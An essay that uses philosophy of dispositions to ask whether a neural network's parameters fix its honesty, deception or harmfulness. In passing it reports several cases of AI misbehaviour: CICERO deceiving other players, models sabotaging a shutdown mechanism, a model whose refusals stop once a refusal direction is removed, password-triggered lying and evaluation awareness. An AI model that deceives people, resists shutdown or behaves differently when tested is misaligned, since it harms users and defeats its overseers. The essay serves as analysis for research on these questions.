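# Whether the behavioural dispositions of neural networks are fixed by their parameters

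## Parameters, inputs and outputs, and three readings of the question

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is an automatic procedure that changes these numbers little by little until the function gives the outputs its makers want. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. People describe these models with words first used for people, such as "honest", "deceptive" or "harmful". Such words ascribe a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. But a finished model is a file of numbers with a recipe for using them, and the question is whether those numbers fix the model's dispositions. The question can be read in several ways, and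 an answer to one reading often doesn't answer another.

### From context to output

Parameters do nothing without an architecture, the fixed pattern of operations that determines where each parameter enters the calculation. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the parameters to a compiled computer program and the architecture to the machine that runs it. Activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, correspond to the machine's working memory, whose contents change from run to run while the program stays the same.

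DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are used to process any one piece of text.

The input to such a model is its context: instructions, the conversation so far, documents, tool results and retrieved memory. Software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, every layer lets each position draw on information from earlier positions and then transforms the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and keeps 7,168 numbers for each position.

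*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the last step with a network small enough to calculate by hand. The context is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has four entries, each an action a customer-service agent can take. After the final layer, the last position holds the activations (1.0, 0.5). The parameters include one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the row for looking up the order is (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying each number in the row by the matching activation and adding the results gives that action a score of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same procedure, with a small constant added in one case, gives 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. A different context would produce different activations, and so different scores, with the same rows.

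A formula called the softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the model chooses. In the toy network it has this effect:

| Action | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
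| Ask | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Every column of the table uses the same parameters and context, but the chance of a denial rises with temperature from about 0.1% to about 8%. A statement about what this network tends to do is therefore incomplete without the temperature.

The program then uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling gives each token a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals its probability, draws a pseudo-random number from that interval, and takes the token whose segment contains the number. At temperature 1, looking up the order has the segment from 0 to 0.637 and escalation has the segment from 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.7 selects escalation. The program appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the calculation for the next one.

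Write θ for the parameters, a for the architecture, x for the context and y for the output, a sequence of tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(y | x; θ, a) = p(y₁ | x; θ, a) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ, a) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ, a)

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out this factorisation and note that the same θ is used at every position in the sequence. Taken over all possible outputs, p(y | x; θ, a) is the model's output distribution for the context x. θ and a stay fixed while the model is in use, whereas x changes with every request. The formula leaves implicit how the model is run, namely the temperature, the decoding rule and the numerical details of the hardware.

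Sampling makes a single answer random, but the distribution it is drawn from need not be. Hydari and Iqbal show that even the sampled answer is reproducible if two copies of a model have the same context, the same decoding code and matching streams of pseudo-random numbers, and if the arithmetic is repeatable. The copies then compute the same first distribution and draw the same first token, so they have the same context at the second step and at every step after it. In commercial services the arithmetic is often not repeatable, because a server processes many users' requests in one batch and the make-up of the batch can change the scores slightly.

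### Where the parameters come from

During pretraining, the network assigns probabilities to the next token in a stretch of text, and the procedure adjusts θ to make the token that actually came next more probable. Baptista and colleagues formulate this as finding the θ that minimises the difference between the distribution of real text and the model's own, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Meta pretrained its LLaMA-3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text and will often continue an instruction rather than follow it.

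Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by changing θ further. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses. Then they collect human comparisons between responses, train a second network to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model towards outputs that the second network scores highly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if its context contains the right material; one early prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. A developer can therefore produce similar behaviour by changing x or θ.

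Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower material. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the existing parameters unchanged and adds small trainable matrices to the layers. These matrices take part in the calculation, so they belong to θ. Leaving them out makes the original and fine-tuned models seem to have the same parameters but different behaviour.

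The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, chiefly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a set of 45 training runs that vary the seed and little else, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting values and the data order separately, in sets of five models. Either source of randomness alone produced almost as much spread in the models' final prediction error as both together (standard deviations of 0.0076 and 0.0072, against 0.0082), and all three figures are tiny. Models with similar average error can still behave differently. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models' output distributions and found that, after diverging early in training, those of larger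 models became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

### Two senses of "fixed"

"Fixed by the parameters" can mean that the parameters determine the dispositions, so that nothing further is needed to say what they are. In ordinary speech, "fixed" also means unable to change. The first meaning does not imply the second. The length of a square's side determines its area, but the area can still change if the side does.

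Retraining a model shows how the two meanings differ. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Afterwards, the model expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model's dispositions cannot change, but it is not evidence against the idea that parameters determine them, because the training changed the parameters. A counterexample to the second idea would need two systems with the *same* parameters and different dispositions, which comparing a model before and after training cannot provide.

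The meanings are still linked. If parameters, architecture and way of running determine the dispositions, then the dispositions won't change unless one of those three does. An assistant whose operator changes none of them between Monday and Friday has the same dispositions on Friday, even if it behaves differently with Friday's users. This permanence is conditional, since a developer can change the parameters, and with them the dispositions, in an afternoon of fine-tuning.

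### Three claims

With the second sense of "fixed" out of the way, three separate claims remain.

The determination claim is that two systems with the same parameters, the same architecture and the same way of running have the same dispositions. The uniqueness claim is that two systems with the same dispositions have the same parameters. The detectability claim is that an investigator can establish which dispositions a model has, either from a feasible number of tests or from access to its parameters. The number of tests has to be feasible, not just finite, because a model with a maximum context length has only finitely many possible contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences just twenty tokens long, which is too many to test.

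A device much simpler than a network shows that these claims are independent of one another. It accepts a whole number from 1 to 10 and lights a lamp if that number matches a stored one, which is its only parameter. All three claims are true of this device, since devices that store the same number behave alike, devices that behave alike store the same number, and trying all ten numbers reveals what any device will do.

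Suppose instead that the device stores two numbers and lights the lamp when the input equals their sum. A device storing 2 and 5 and a device storing 3 and 4 both light the lamp only at 7, so uniqueness fails. Determination still holds, because equal pairs have equal sums. Detectability also holds, because ten tries still reveal the behaviour, though not the stored pair.

Detectability fails on its own if the device again stores one number, but takes inputs of up to a hundred digits and scrambles each by a fixed rule before comparing it with the stored number. The rule must never give two inputs the same result, and it must be easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse, as cryptographers believe some rules are. Two such devices still behave identically if and only if their stored numbers are equal. But an investigator who knew both the rule and the stored number could test the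 device for a lifetime without learning which input lights the lamp.

Determination fails if we add a switch to the original device's casing that reverses the lamp, because two devices that both store 7 behave in opposite ways when their switches differ. The other claims still hold, since ten tries are enough to find out what either device does, and devices that behave alike must still store the same number. Combining the alterations produces every remaining case. For example, a device with both the switch and the scrambling rule satisfies only uniqueness.

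One could reply that the switch is part of the device's architecture, or that its position is part of the input. Either choice preserves determination. Language models have many such switches, including the temperature, an added LoRA matrix and a hidden instruction at the start of the context. The determination claim is therefore only as definite as its list of what the two systems must share, which is why the list includes architecture and way of running as well as parameters. A hidden instruction needs no separate entry because it is part of the context, and a disposition already concerns what a system would do in different contexts.

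### Supervenience

The determination claim asserts a relation that philosophers call supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set of properties B if no two things can differ in A without differing in B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* treats determination as the same relation described from B's side, so B determines A if things that are alike in B must be alike in A. It gives the example, adapted from Paul Teller, of an assembly line that turns out physically identical watches. If one of them keeps good time, they all do. For a language model, A is its dispositions, and B is its parameters, its architecture and the way it is run.

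The word "can" in the definition means that supervenience covers possible copies as well as actual ones, so finding that every pair of identical models in existence agreed would not be enough to establish it. The relation may also hold in only one direction. Two computers cannot differ in their program without some difference in circuitry, but their circuitry can differ while the program stays the same. Determination in this sense leaves the uniqueness claim open. It also leaves detectability open, because even where supervenience holds as a matter of logic, people may not be able to know that it does by reflection alone, let alone infer one set of properties from the other.

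Supervenience is a weak relation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes it as a pattern of covariation, and records an old worry that such a pattern may only be a sign that one thing determines another, not the determination itself. The explanation of *why* identical models must agree has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the calculation that leads from θ and x to the output distribution. Supervenience also doesn't require small causes to have only small effects. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men are physical duplicates except that one wears aftershave, and supervenience by itself allows one of them to be conscious and the other not. Similarly, a network that turned from honest to deceptive when a single parameter changed in its tenth decimal place would still satisfy the determination claim.

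Duplicates can also differ in some of their properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last microphysical detail. The copy has the same shapes and colours as the original, but it is a forgery and would sell for far less at Sotheby's. Two identical copies of a language model can likewise differ in who owns them and in how much damage their answers have done. The determination claim is plausible for honesty, deceptiveness and harmfulness only to the extent that these properties are more like the painting's colours than its auction price.

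## What it means for a network to be disposed to honesty, deception or harm

Whether a network's honesty belongs to the network alone, like a painting's colours, or is partly set by things outside it, like the painting's auction price, depends on what a disposition is and what the word "honest" adds to it. In the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), "honest" and "fragile" are conventional disposition words because they mention neither a trigger nor a response, while a canonical phrase such as "disposed to break when struck" mentions both. Understanding a claim about a model's honesty therefore requires finding the canonical phrases behind it and knowing what "disposed to do B in circumstances C" means. Philosophers have mostly studied such phrases using examples like glasses and electrical wires, but much of what they found applies to networks.

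### The simple conditional analysis

On the simple conditional analysis, x is disposed to do B in circumstances C if and only if x would do B if C occurred. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, gives the example of an irascible man, who would become angry if provoked. The conditional must be a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. In elementary logic, "if anyone strikes it, it breaks" is true of every object that nobody ever strikes, so an anvil that was never struck would count as fragile.

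Lewis and many others reject the simple analysis because a thing can be disposed to do something in a given context even if it would not do it there, and the reverse. People still rely on something like this analysis when they infer a model's dispositions from its test results. It is appealing for networks because their counterfactuals are easier to check than those of a glass. A broken glass can't be tested again, but anyone with a model's parameters can give a fresh copy the context C a thousand times and count how often B follows.

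### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin's counterexample is a dead wire connected to a device that he calls an electro-fink. The device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so according to the simple analysis the wire is already live, when in fact it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor approaches. That wire is disposed to conduct but would not conduct if a conductor touched it. Lewis calls such a disposition finkish, meaning that it would vanish if anyone tested it.

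One objection is that the touch must come slightly before the change, so the current would flow in the interval. Lewis replies that many responses take time. For example, a sensitive, fast-acting circuit breaker cuts the current only after it has started to flow, but soon enough to prevent an electrocution.

Language models produce answers one token at a time, which gives a monitoring program the same kind of interval in which to act. Suppose a chat service runs a model that would write out instructions for making a poison, but a monitor swaps in the parameters of a more cautious model as soon as such an answer begins. The original model has the harmful disposition, yet no user sees the full instructions. Conversely, a service could run a harmless model but load a LoRA adapter trained on harmful text whenever someone asks about poisons. Users would then get the instructions, even though the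 model without the adapter is not disposed to give them.

A mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but would not break if someone struck it. Alexander Bird's example is a poison whose victim has taken an antidote. Handfield (2008) explains in *Unfinkable dispositions* that the antidote doesn't remove the causal basis of the poison's disposition, but interferes with the process by which the poison would kill.

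An output filter masks a language model's tendencies without changing them. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of producing harmful instructions in some context, and a separate program deletes every such answer before the user sees it. The user's chance of receiving the instructions falls to zero, but the output distribution p(y | x; θ, a) stays the same because the filter acts only after the model has produced y. Anyone who obtains the parameters and runs the model without the filter will still get harmful instructions 30% of the time in that context.

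Lewis's example of a mimic is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A nearby Hater of Styrofoam would hear the sound and tear the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck, but it isn't disposed to. A model that refuses dangerous requests could be in a similar position. The program running it might treat every refusal as an error, forward the request to an unrestricted model and return that model's answer under the first one's name. Dangerous requests would then reliably get dangerous answers, and the refusals would help cause them, as the sound helps cause the dish to break. Someone who saw only the service's answers would wrongly blame the first model for them.

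Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis by specifying the circumstances more exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. Kroll (2017) objects in *Teleological Dispositions* that if Choi were right, it would be hard to see why so many philosophers have taken finks and masks for counterexamples. Whoever is right about glass, the distinction is useful for networks, because the unfiltered model is disposed to give harmful instructions and the filtered service is not. A company that only sells access to the service may care mostly about the service's disposition, but one that is about to publish the parameters needs to know the model's.

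Lewis argues against this defence with an example about duplicates. A sorcerer resolves to protect one glass from a production line by casting a spell the moment anyone strikes it. Until then he does nothing to the glass, so it remains an exact duplicate of its neighbours. The neighbours are fragile, so his glass is fragile too, because intrinsic duplicates under the same laws of nature "are disposed alike". By the same argument, two copies of a parameter file have the same dispositions even if only one is behind a filter.

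Lewis therefore proposes a reformed analysis, on which, roughly, x is disposed to do B in C if and only if x has some intrinsic property that would join with C to cause B, provided that C occurred and x kept the property for long enough. For a network, the obvious candidate for this property is its parameters in their architecture. An evaluator can easily make sure that the network keeps them by running a copy that no other program can alter halfway through an answer. This deals with finks. Schlosser notes in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that masks remain a problem, since a packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break. An evaluator can avoid an external mask by reading the network's output before it is filtered.

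That does not help if the obstacle is part of the network. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment in which researchers found a direction that mediates refusal in the activations of several published models. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and their general abilities stayed close to normal. Were the original models already disposed to help with harmful requests, with refusal masking that disposition?

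Choi holds that an object is not fragile if it has the microstructure of fragile glass but also a built-in property that would destroy this microstructure if anyone struck the object. By the same reasoning, a model that reliably refuses is not disposed to help, and acquires that disposition only when someone alters its calculation. Several philosophers reject Choi's view. Whether or not one calls the model disposed to help, a full description should mention both that it refuses as it stands and that a small change would make it comply.

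### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

Lewis's argument about the sorcerer assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning they depend on the thing itself and the laws of nature but not on what is nearby. If some dispositions are extrinsic, two identical models could differ in them, and the determination claim would be false of those dispositions.

Sydney Shoemaker gives the example of a key that is disposed to open his front door. The key loses this disposition when someone fits a new lock, though the key itself has not changed. Jennifer McKitrick argues that many everyday dispositions can also change while the object stays the same, among them weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognisability. An astronaut who would make a bathroom scale read 60 kilograms on Earth would make it read only about 10 on the Moon. A town becomes less vulnerable to floods when engineers build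 a dam far upstream.

Defenders of intrinsic dispositions reply that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps whatever lock is on Shoemaker's door. Seungbae Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) adds that McKitrick's definition conflicts with the intuition that an object would have its dispositions even if nothing else existed. That intuition is stronger for fragility than for vulnerability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that not all dispositions are intrinsic.

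Networks provide many examples that support McKitrick's side. A model that names the prime minister correctly in March may be wrong in April after an election, even though its parameters and its answer are the same. A model that writes commands for a computer can wipe a company's records if its operator lets the commands run, but not if the operator only displays them on a screen. So accuracy and harmfulness, described this way, are extrinsic.

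The reply about the key shows how to find a closely related intrinsic disposition, by including the surroundings in the description of B or C. One can replace "disposed to name the prime minister" with "disposed to name the person who held the office when training ended", and "disposed to wipe records" with "disposed to write a deletion command in contexts of a certain kind". Identical copies that run in the same way will share these redescribed dispositions.

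### A graded definition

All of this still treats a disposition as something a thing either has or lacks. That suits networks badly, because a model that samples its answers usually has only some probability of lying in a given context. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raise the general problem that one vase can be more fragile than another, whereas a counterfactual is just true or false. They propose that x is disposed to do B in C if and only if x would do B in a suitable proportion of the fully specific cases of C. Finks and masks then pose little difficulty for this account, since a fragile glass still breaks in most of the cases where someone strikes it, even if a sorcerer intervenes in a few. The main challenge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is making sense of the proportion, because there are infinitely many cases and some should count for more than others.

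A language model with a maximum context length has only finitely many contexts, and an investigator can state outright how much each should count. Let w(x) be the weight of context x within the class C, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let P(B | x; θ, a) be the probability that the model does B in x, which is the sum of p(y | x; θ, a) over every output y that counts as an instance of B. The strength of the disposition is then the average probability of B over C:

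D(B, C) = Σₓ w(x) × P(B | x; θ, a)

Suppose that a model lies in 1% of ordinary contexts and in 40% of pressured ones, in which the truth would get in the way of a task such as meeting a sales target. If pressured contexts make up 1% of C, the model's overall rate of lying is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0139, or 1.39%.

If they make up half of C, the rate is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.205, or 20.5%.

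Even the ranking of models can depend on C. A second model that lies in 3% of contexts, pressured or not, lies more often than the first when 1% of contexts are pressured and far less often when half are. The two models lie equally often when about 5.1% of contexts are pressured.

The parameters, together with the architecture and how the network is run, fix the conditional rates of 1% and 40%, but the share of C that is pressured depends on where people use the model or on what an investigator wants to know. Two investigators can therefore agree on everything about the network and still give different figures for its honesty.

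An average can also hide a rare trigger. If a model lies whenever its context contains a certain password and never otherwise, its rate of lying is near zero over any realistic mixture of contexts but 100% over contexts with the password. Manley and Wasserman call such weak spots Achilles' heels. A block of concrete is not fragile just because one precisely aimed blow would split it, but that blow matters more than the average to anyone who knows where to aim.

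B also needs a boundary. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly scored the same set of model answers for misalignment, varying which language model acted as judge and whether answers exactly at the threshold counted. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### Honesty, accuracy, lying and deception

Accuracy is agreement with the facts. Honesty is agreement between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, measures the two separately. The testers ask a model neutral questions to find out what it represents as true, and then place it in a context that pushes it towards a different answer. Accuracy compares the model's apparent belief with the facts, and honesty compares its statement under pressure with that belief. Take the question whether the standard set of emoji includes a seahorse, which it does not:

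| The model represents | Under pressure, the model states | Belief accurate? | Statement honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | There is none | Yes | Yes |
| There is one | There is one | No | Yes |
| There is none | There is one | Yes | No |
| There is one | There is none | No | No |

In the last row, the model states a truth dishonestly. Ren and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more accurate but not more honest. A test that only counted true statements could not show this difference.

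On the usual definition, someone lies when they state something they believe to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* takes the traditional definition of deception from James Mahon, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes therefore deceives no one. A car dealer can also deceive a customer without lying, by saying that no buyer has ever complained about a car when the car has never had a buyer.

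Honesty, lying and deception all involve belief, and lying and deception also involve intention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether models have the cognitive states that lying and deceiving require. Some researchers avoid this question by defining deception through behaviour. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth, and states that this does not require a system literally to have beliefs or goals. One of the paper's examples is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack.

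Thormann argues that behavioural definitions do not consistently separate deception from error. In his example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, and she believes it is Tuesday when it is Monday. When John mocks her for getting the day wrong, she shows him the phone to stop him, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday. Mary has caused a false belief that serves her goal of not being mocked, but she has made a mistake and not deceived anyone. A model can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its training data include forum posts about a seahorse emoji, and it comes to represent the emoji as real. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to one of the posts, because answers with sources please users. Thormann directs the argument at definitions by Tarsney and Dung, and grants that neither offered a full definition of strategic deception. The problem also applies to the definition by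 Park and colleagues, because it is close to Dung's.

Thormann's alternative uses simplified versions of belief and desire, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires. These are internal states that together cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs are true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either can change the behaviour. Even a thermostat has g-beliefs and g-desires, in the form of its measured and target temperatures. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to hold a false belief that it g-believes to be false, and does so because it g-desires that they hold that belief and g-believes that its behaviour will have this effect. The seahorse model does not strategically deceive anyone, since it represents the emoji as real.

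The argument shows that a single exchange can fit both error and deception, but not that a wider range of behaviour must. When nothing depends on the answer, a mistaken model will still say that the emoji exists, whereas a deceptive one will usually answer correctly, and MASK relies on this difference.

Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception formally using structural causal games. These are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with rules for calculating how each depends on the others, so an analyst can change one element and work out what the agents would have done. The paper defines belief and intention by what an agent would do in different circumstances. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. It deceives another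 agent if it intentionally causes that agent to hold a false belief that it does not hold itself. Ward and colleagues derive graphical criteria for deception and use them to reduce it in reinforcement learning agents and language models. Their approach suits games better than open-ended conversation, because the analyst has to specify the payoffs first and nobody has done this for a chat assistant.

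Thormann's remaining argument is that a skilled deceiver could behave exactly like an honest system wherever anyone checks. Evaluation awareness, in which a model answers neutral questions differently when there are signs of a test, would undermine MASK's comparison. Tarsney argues that a system able to persuade people to buy harmful products is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but expects a system with the relevant internal states to be more dangerous, because it can adapt its falsehoods to each listener.

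The definitions also differ in what identical copies of a model must share. Deception requires a hearer who comes to believe something false, so one copy may deceive thousands of people while another, whose users know the subject, deceives nobody. Both copies can still share the disposition to mislead hearers who know nothing about the subject. Under Thormann's definition, an internal state is a g-belief only if it exists because it was useful in training or because a designer intended it. A network whose parameters matched a trained model's by pure chance would give the same answers, but it would have no g-beliefs and could not strategically deceive anyone. Whether a system is deceptive in Thormann's sense therefore depends partly on its history. Ordinary copies of a model inherit its history along with its parameters, so in practice they would never differ in this way.

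### What a claim of deception has to establish

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for claims of this sort. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model's outputs fit a stated definition in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect, such as misleading people, and usually requires human participants. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, and requires interventions and tests of rival explanations. The levels are not cumulative, since a study can identify the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour harms anyone.

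They complain that researchers often describe behavioural evidence with words such as "deception" and "self-preservation", which readers take as claims about causes. In one study, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down even when they were told to allow the shutdown. The researchers took this as a sign of self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Both explanations fit the observed rate of sabotage, but they imply different dispositions, because a model that was only confused should stop resisting when the instructions are clear. Gupta and colleagues raise a similar doubt about MASK, whose contexts often assign the model a role, so a model that states a falsehood may be following an instruction to play a part.

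By this standard, even Park and colleagues' modest definition of deception requires substantial evidence. It takes functional evidence to show that people acquired false beliefs, and causal evidence to show that those beliefs were a means to something else. One could object that insisting on such proof gives developers an excuse for delay, as demands for more evidence did with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and follow-up research, but not describing the model's intentions as settled.

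### From dispositions to character

Calling a person honest usually implies not only that they rarely lie but also that they have what Aristotle called a *hexis*, a stable organisation of dispositions. He distinguishes the virtuous person, whose feelings agree with reason, from the merely continent one, who acts the same way despite a contrary inclination. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies these ideas to language models and argues that a model's outputs under sampled conditions are not enough to identify the dispositions that produced them.

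Zare sets three conditions for emotional character. The first is regulatory embodiment, which means that some internal variables must affect both the system's ability to keep going and its behaviour. A low battery limits what a robot can do, whereas a sentence about a low battery need not change what a language model does. The second is temporal continuity, in which past events change how the agent evaluates new ones. Retrieving a note about an earlier conversation does not meet this condition, because it only adds tokens to the context. The third is an integrated self-model, which ties the agent's stakes and history to values that persist when its instructions change. Zare thinks that current language models do not meet these conditions but that an artificial system could. Meeting them would not make a system good, in Zare's view, because a vicious character can be just as stable as a virtuous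 one.

Zare proposed these conditions and describes their necessity as "argued rather than demonstrated". They are more convincing for fear or shame, which need a self with something to lose, than for honesty, because a stable tendency to state only what one represents as true does not obviously require a battery. The continuity condition matters more here, because it implies that character forms through experience. An ordinary deployed model keeps the same θ through every conversation, so its conversations cannot form its character unless someone trains on them. In Zare's equations, θ stands for both the learned parameters and any state that depends on memory. An agent with character in this sense would have dispositions that its trained parameters alone did not fix.

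Some philosophers doubt that people have character in the traditional sense either. Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 paper, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), draw on experiments in which small features of a situation predict behaviour better than people expect. In 1973 Darley and Batson sent students at a theological seminary to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. In the 1920s Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one kind of situation only weakly predicted the same child's honesty in another. Doris concludes that people mostly have local traits, such as honesty in a particular kind of test, rather than global ones. Critics reply that people do differ consistently when researchers average their behaviour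 over many situations, and that Aristotle never thought virtue was common.

The model that lies in 1% of ordinary contexts and 40% of pressured ones has two local traits of the kind Doris describes. Averaging the rates over many situations, as his critics do with people, gives D(B, C), which again depends on how the contexts are weighted. The Aristotelian standard is stricter because it requires honesty under pressure as well as on average. One way to express it is to replace the average with the highest value of P(B | x; θ, a) in C. For this model, that value is at least 40%, however rare the pressured contexts are.

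## The argument that parameters fix dispositions

Whether an investigator measures a model's honesty by its average rate of lying or by its rate in the worst context, the calculation starts from the model's output distributions. This suggests a short argument for the determination claim:

1. A model's parameters, its architecture and the way of running it fix its output distribution for every context.
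2. A behavioural disposition is a fact about a model's outputs across contexts.
3. Therefore, two systems with the same parameters, architecture and way of running have the same dispositions.

If r denotes the way of running, which earlier formulas left implicit, the output distribution becomes p(y | x; θ, a, r). Premise 1 then means that two systems with the same θ, a and r have the same p for every x. Premise 2 means that some rule maps all of a model's output distributions, taken together, to the disposition. D(B, C) is such a rule once someone has chosen the behaviour, the class of contexts and the weights. A rule always gives the same result for the same distributions, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

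Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs. If honesty is agreement between what a model states and what it represents as true, it depends partly on the model's internal activity. Two models could in principle give the same outputs in every context while representing different things, so honesty would not depend on outputs alone. Copies of one model can't differ in this way, because θ, a and r fix the activations as well as the outputs for each context. The conclusion therefore still follows if both premises refer to "outputs and internal activity". This wider version covers every definition except those that depend on a model's history, as Thormann's does.

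### Why the architecture is on the list

Suppose the last layer of a tiny network has the parameters 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the final activations are (1, 1). If the architecture arranges the parameters as two rows, (1, 2) and (0, 1), the two tokens in the vocabulary get scores of 3 and 1. If it arranges them as two columns, the rows become (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the scores are 1 and 3. With the same parameters and input, greedy decoding picks the first token under one architecture and the second under the other.

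The architecture also has to include the table that turns the network's output into words. A network computes a score for, say, entry 4,217, and only the table links that entry to "approve". Swapping the output entries for "approve" and "deny" would reverse a loan assistant's decisions without changing any parameters.

### Identical requests with different answers

In 2025 engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to 0, so the program always took the most probable token. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that they got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

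Computers store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010, so the total depends on the order of the additions. Real formats behave the same way on a finer scale. When the engineers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

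Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, spread a calculation over many cores. Thinking Machines reject the popular explanation that the order changes between identical requests because GPUs combine the cores' results in whatever order the cores finish. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, and a language model producing an answer doesn't normally use operations whose order depends on which core finishes first.

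The real cause is that the server processes users' requests in batches. The small programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, split up the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The load on the server therefore affects the numbers computed for each user, even though no information passes between users. When the engineers rewrote the kernels to add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a test workload from 26 seconds to 42.

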